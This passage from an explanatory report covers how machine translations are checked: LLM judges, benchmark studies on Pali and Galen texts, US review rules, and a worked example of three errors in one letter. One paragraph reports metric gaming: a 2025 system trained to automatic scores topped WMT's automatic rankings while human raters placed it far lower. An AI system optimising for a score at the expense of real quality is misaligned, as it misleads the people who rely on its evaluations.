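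The scores contain mistakes. A researcher with experience as a translator re-examined 40 of the Serbian documents and found that the original annotators had missed some nonexistent words and marked some correct passages as errors. They had also penalised some translations heavily for using the Latin alphabet where the task required Cyrillic, although the choice of alphabet doesn't affect meaning.

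WMT (2026) planned to have people compare translations side by side, and to include every system rather than continue to select them by automatic scores. The organisers also made the test harder. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, says that the best systems had mostly "solved" an earlier WMT test and that the 2026 test is significantly more difficult. The organisers of that year's contest on specialist vocabulary concluded that "the hard part is finding the terms, not using them", according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. A model can follow a glossary, but somebody first has to notice that an ordinary-looking word such as "sentencia" belongs in it.

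*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages that current systems get wrong. One is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although only men can hold a men's record. The collection includes only examples for which at least eight of ten machine translations failed, so it does not measure how often ordinary translations are wrong. But the nurses example shows that leading systems from different companies can make the same mistake in a simple sentence.

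### Scoring a translation without a reference

Many organisations want software to pick out bad translations so that people need to read only those. A new record has no reference translation to score against, so quality estimation predicts quality from the source and the translation alone.

For years, automatic checking was poor at finding serious errors. In 2021, WMT asked entrants to detect errors that could affect health, safety, legal rights or money. *INVAR-Agri* reports that the best system for English-to-German translations had a Matthews correlation of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

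Large language models now do better. In a method called GEMBA, a model reads the source and the translation and gives a score from 0 to 100. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* tested it on the same 3,000 Pali translations that the study used for back-translation. Three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored each translation, and the study averaged their scores. The table shows what would happen if an expert reviewed only the translations with the worst scores:

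| Share reviewed | Major errors caught, out of 207 | Major errors left | Chance that an unreviewed translation has no major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 207 | 93.1% |
| Worst 10% | 169 | 38 | 98.6% |
| Worst 20% | 196 | 11 | 99.5% |

GEMBA was a far better guide than back-translation. Reviewing the 20% of translations that back-translation ranked worst still left about 68 major errors. COMETKiwi, an older quality-estimation program, ranked the Pali translations almost at random, perhaps because its training data included little or nothing like them.

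These figures are somewhat too favourable to GEMBA, because the same three models were also used to label which translations contained major errors. They had a published English translation as a reference for the labelling, but an error they shared could still affect both the scores and the labels. The study's author, who has formal training in Pali, therefore judged 500 translations separately and found 91 major errors. Reviewing the 100 translations with the worst scores would have caught 67 of these and missed 24 (26%). The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, and it had nearly as many major errors as the number of translations to be reviewed, which made a high catch rate harder to achieve.

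The results depend heavily on how capable the judges are. When models about as capable as the translators replaced the three judges, a review of the worst 10% caught 61% of the major errors instead of 82%. Someone who already translates with the best available model has no stronger model to use as a judge, so the results in the table may not apply.

A very low score is strong evidence that a translation is wrong. Of the translations that at least one of the stronger judges scored at 60 or below, 80% contained a major error. But this threshold flagged only 53% of all major errors, so a translation without a low score is much less certain to be right.

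A good automatic score also means less if the translation system was trained to achieve one. In 2025, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in WMT's automatic rankings for every language pair but one, yet people placed it well below the best systems. Its developers had trained it to do well on similar automatic scores. It had the best automatic result for Egyptian Arabic, but people gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the human translation. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that AI checkers also missed in the experiment described earlier.

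Even a language-model judge may favour some kinds of translation over others. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used one to rank systems in 21 language pairs. The judge ranked human-corrected machine translations above translations people had written from scratch. The corrected versions may have been more polished, but the paper also suggests that the judge may favour translations that stay close to the source. A judge with that preference would probably give "my boss" a good score as a translation of "mi jefe".

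A judge may also share the translator's mistake and accept the Czech word for female nurses. Zouhar and colleagues therefore write a rule for each example that describes the likely error, and have the judge check the translation against that rule instead of giving a general score. A model that could not translate the sentence correctly may still be able to tell whether the Czech word implies that the nurses are women.

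People who rely on translations can use the same idea. They can ask a second model whether the letter states that the brother signed the confession, and which words state this, rather than whether the translation is good. The specific question directs the model to the word "no", which has little effect on a general score, but somebody has to think of the question first.

### Ancient texts and archives

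Zainaldin and colleagues tested how well language models translate when hardly anyone can check the result. They took ten passages from Galen's untranslated drug book and ten from *On Mixtures*, a more philosophical work with two recent English translations. 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each translated all twenty passages, for a total of 60 translations.

At least two specialists marked the errors in every translation without knowing which model had written it, then met to settle their differences. Minor and major errors counted as in the MQM scheme described earlier, and critical errors counted 25 points each. The score was

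100 − 100 × (error points / number of words),

so one critical error in a 200-word passage took off 12.5 points. The results differed sharply between the two books:

| | *On Mixtures* | Drug book |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Critical errors in 30 translations | 5 | 57 |
| Translations that passed | 26 | 13 |

A translation passed only if it scored at least 87 and contained no critical error. The researchers recommend this strict rule for readers who cannot check the Greek.

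Three of the ten passages from the drug book accounted for 49 of its 57 critical errors. Two of those three contained so many rare ingredient names that all three models failed badly, and one ChatGPT translation scored 0. The other seven passages averaged 93.1, nearly as high as *On Mixtures*, but still had more critical errors per translation, so an average score can hide critical errors.

The models may have done better on *On Mixtures* partly because its published translations were in their training data. The models' wording was much closer to the reference translations for that book than for the drug book, even on the easier passages. Zainaldin and colleagues say this is consistent with memorisation but does not prove it. That possibility supports the earlier advice to test a translator on material that has never been public.

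In two of the better passages, all three models made critical errors. Comparing the three translations would reveal these errors only if the models made different mistakes. On the Pali texts, the study measured how far each translation differed in meaning from two other translations of the same passage. Reviewing the 20% of translations that differed most would have caught only an estimated 41% of major errors.

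Rare vocabulary was a good predictor of poor translation. In the Galen study, the correlation between the rarity of a passage's technical terms and its score was −0.97, although two very badly translated passages probably account for much of that correlation. In the Pali study, before looking at any translation, the researcher ranked passages by how rare and unusual their wording was. The top 20% contained an estimated 49% of the major errors.

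Before translating anything, an archive can use a program to count the rare words on each page, even if nobody on the staff can read the language. It can then send the translations of the pages with the most rare words to a specialist, though a high count doesn't necessarily mean a translation is wrong. The specialist also needs to check a random sample of the other pages to estimate how many errors they contain.

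Both studies began with typed and edited texts, so their error rates leave out the first two stages of the chain. A handwritten archive will also have transcription errors. Its staff can measure these separately by having someone type out a random sample of pages from the scans and comparing the result with the existing transcription. That person needs to be able to read the script and handwriting, but may not need to understand the documents well enough to translate them.

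### Rules on human review

US health care regulations require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The rule, part of *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), dates from May 2024 and was still in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, on 16 July 2026. It applies mainly to hospitals, insurers and other health organisations that receive federal money.

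The Department of Health and Human Services wrote the rule after reviewing research on machine translation. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* quotes the department's conclusion that every study had found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Those studies tested older systems, so the rates are probably lower now in common languages. There is still reason for a review, because a patient usually cannot tell which instruction is wrong.

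The review can come after the patient sees the translation. A later letter from the department asks for it "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. This is sensible in an emergency, but a patient may have followed a wrong dosage by the time the reviewer finds the error. The letter also states that an employee who merely claims to know the language does not count as qualified. Mondaq notes that the regulations do not prohibit machine translation but leave some doubt about how they apply to newer AI tools.

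The rule also doesn't specify how many errors the reviewer has to catch, so a hospital that wants to know how well its own review works would have to plant errors in translations and count how many the reviewer finds.

Asylum systems are less consistent. US immigration courts require translators to certify in writing that they are competent and that the translation is accurate. This makes someone responsible for the translation but does not measure how accurate it is. An applicant who can afford only an app has nobody qualified to sign.

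Officials also use machine translation. Taipei Times (2023) cites a 2019 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that immigration officials had instructions to use Google Translate when they examined refugees' social media posts. Immigration authorities disclosed little about such tools, so it was unclear how widely they used them. The Lowy Institute reports that some people have gone through court proceedings with machine translation and no human interpreter. In such cases, the person with the most at stake may be the only one in the room who understands the original words, but cannot read the translation.

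### One letter and four checks

The sister's letter contains three errors, and each of the four checks catches a different set of them. The table assumes that the checks use the full translation, because the summary has already lost the weekday:

| Check | 7 March became 1 March | "Did not" is missing | "Gave judgment" became "passed sentence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot check | Catches it from the scan, misses it from the transcript | Usually catches it | Catches it if the checker knows legal Spanish |
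| Round trip | Misses it | Catches it if the comparison looks for negations | Misses it |
| Second translator | Catches it only if it works from the scan | Very probably catches it | Uncertain |
| Consistency probe | Catches it from the weekday | Misses it on the facts, but repeated translation may catch it | Misses it without outside evidence |

The date was already wrong in the transcript. Translating "1 March" back into Spanish won't reveal the error, because it correctly gives "1 de marzo", which matches the transcript. A second translator working from the same transcript will also give 1 March. One working from the scan may read the faint figure correctly, and the two dates will then differ. Someone who knows no Spanish can then check the scan, because the numerals are the same in both languages. Checking a calendar is even easier, since the record gives the day as Tuesday and 1 March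 2023 was not a Tuesday.

The missing "not" is probably a slip that another translator would not repeat, so a second translation should expose it. Translating back into Spanish gives "Mi hermano firmó la confesión", without the "no". But the back-translation of both sentences has 16 of the transcript's 17 words in the right order, so a program that measures only similarity could easily pass it. Checking the names, dates and facts would not expose the error, because a man could plausibly sign a confession and then be sentenced. Translating the letter several times may expose the slip if the translator makes it only occasionally.

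A Spanish speaker who compares the letter with the translation would usually notice the missing word. In a large archive, however, somebody first has to choose that letter for checking, because a random sample would probably not include it.

"Passed sentence" is the hardest error to catch. Translated back into Spanish, it becomes "dictó sentencia", exactly what the sister wrote. The correct translation, "gave judgment", might come back as "emitió su fallo", which means the same but looks like a mismatch. A second translator may choose the right English phrase or the same wrong one. Translating the letter again may produce "passed sentence" every time, and a bilingual relative without legal knowledge may not notice the error.

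If the other two errors were corrected, the letter would give the right date and state that the brother did not sign, but an official would still believe that a court had convicted him. The official would learn more by asking a language model or a Spanish-speaking lawyer whether "dictó sentencia" can describe an acquittal. Either could answer that it can, and the official could then ask the applicant for the judgment itself.
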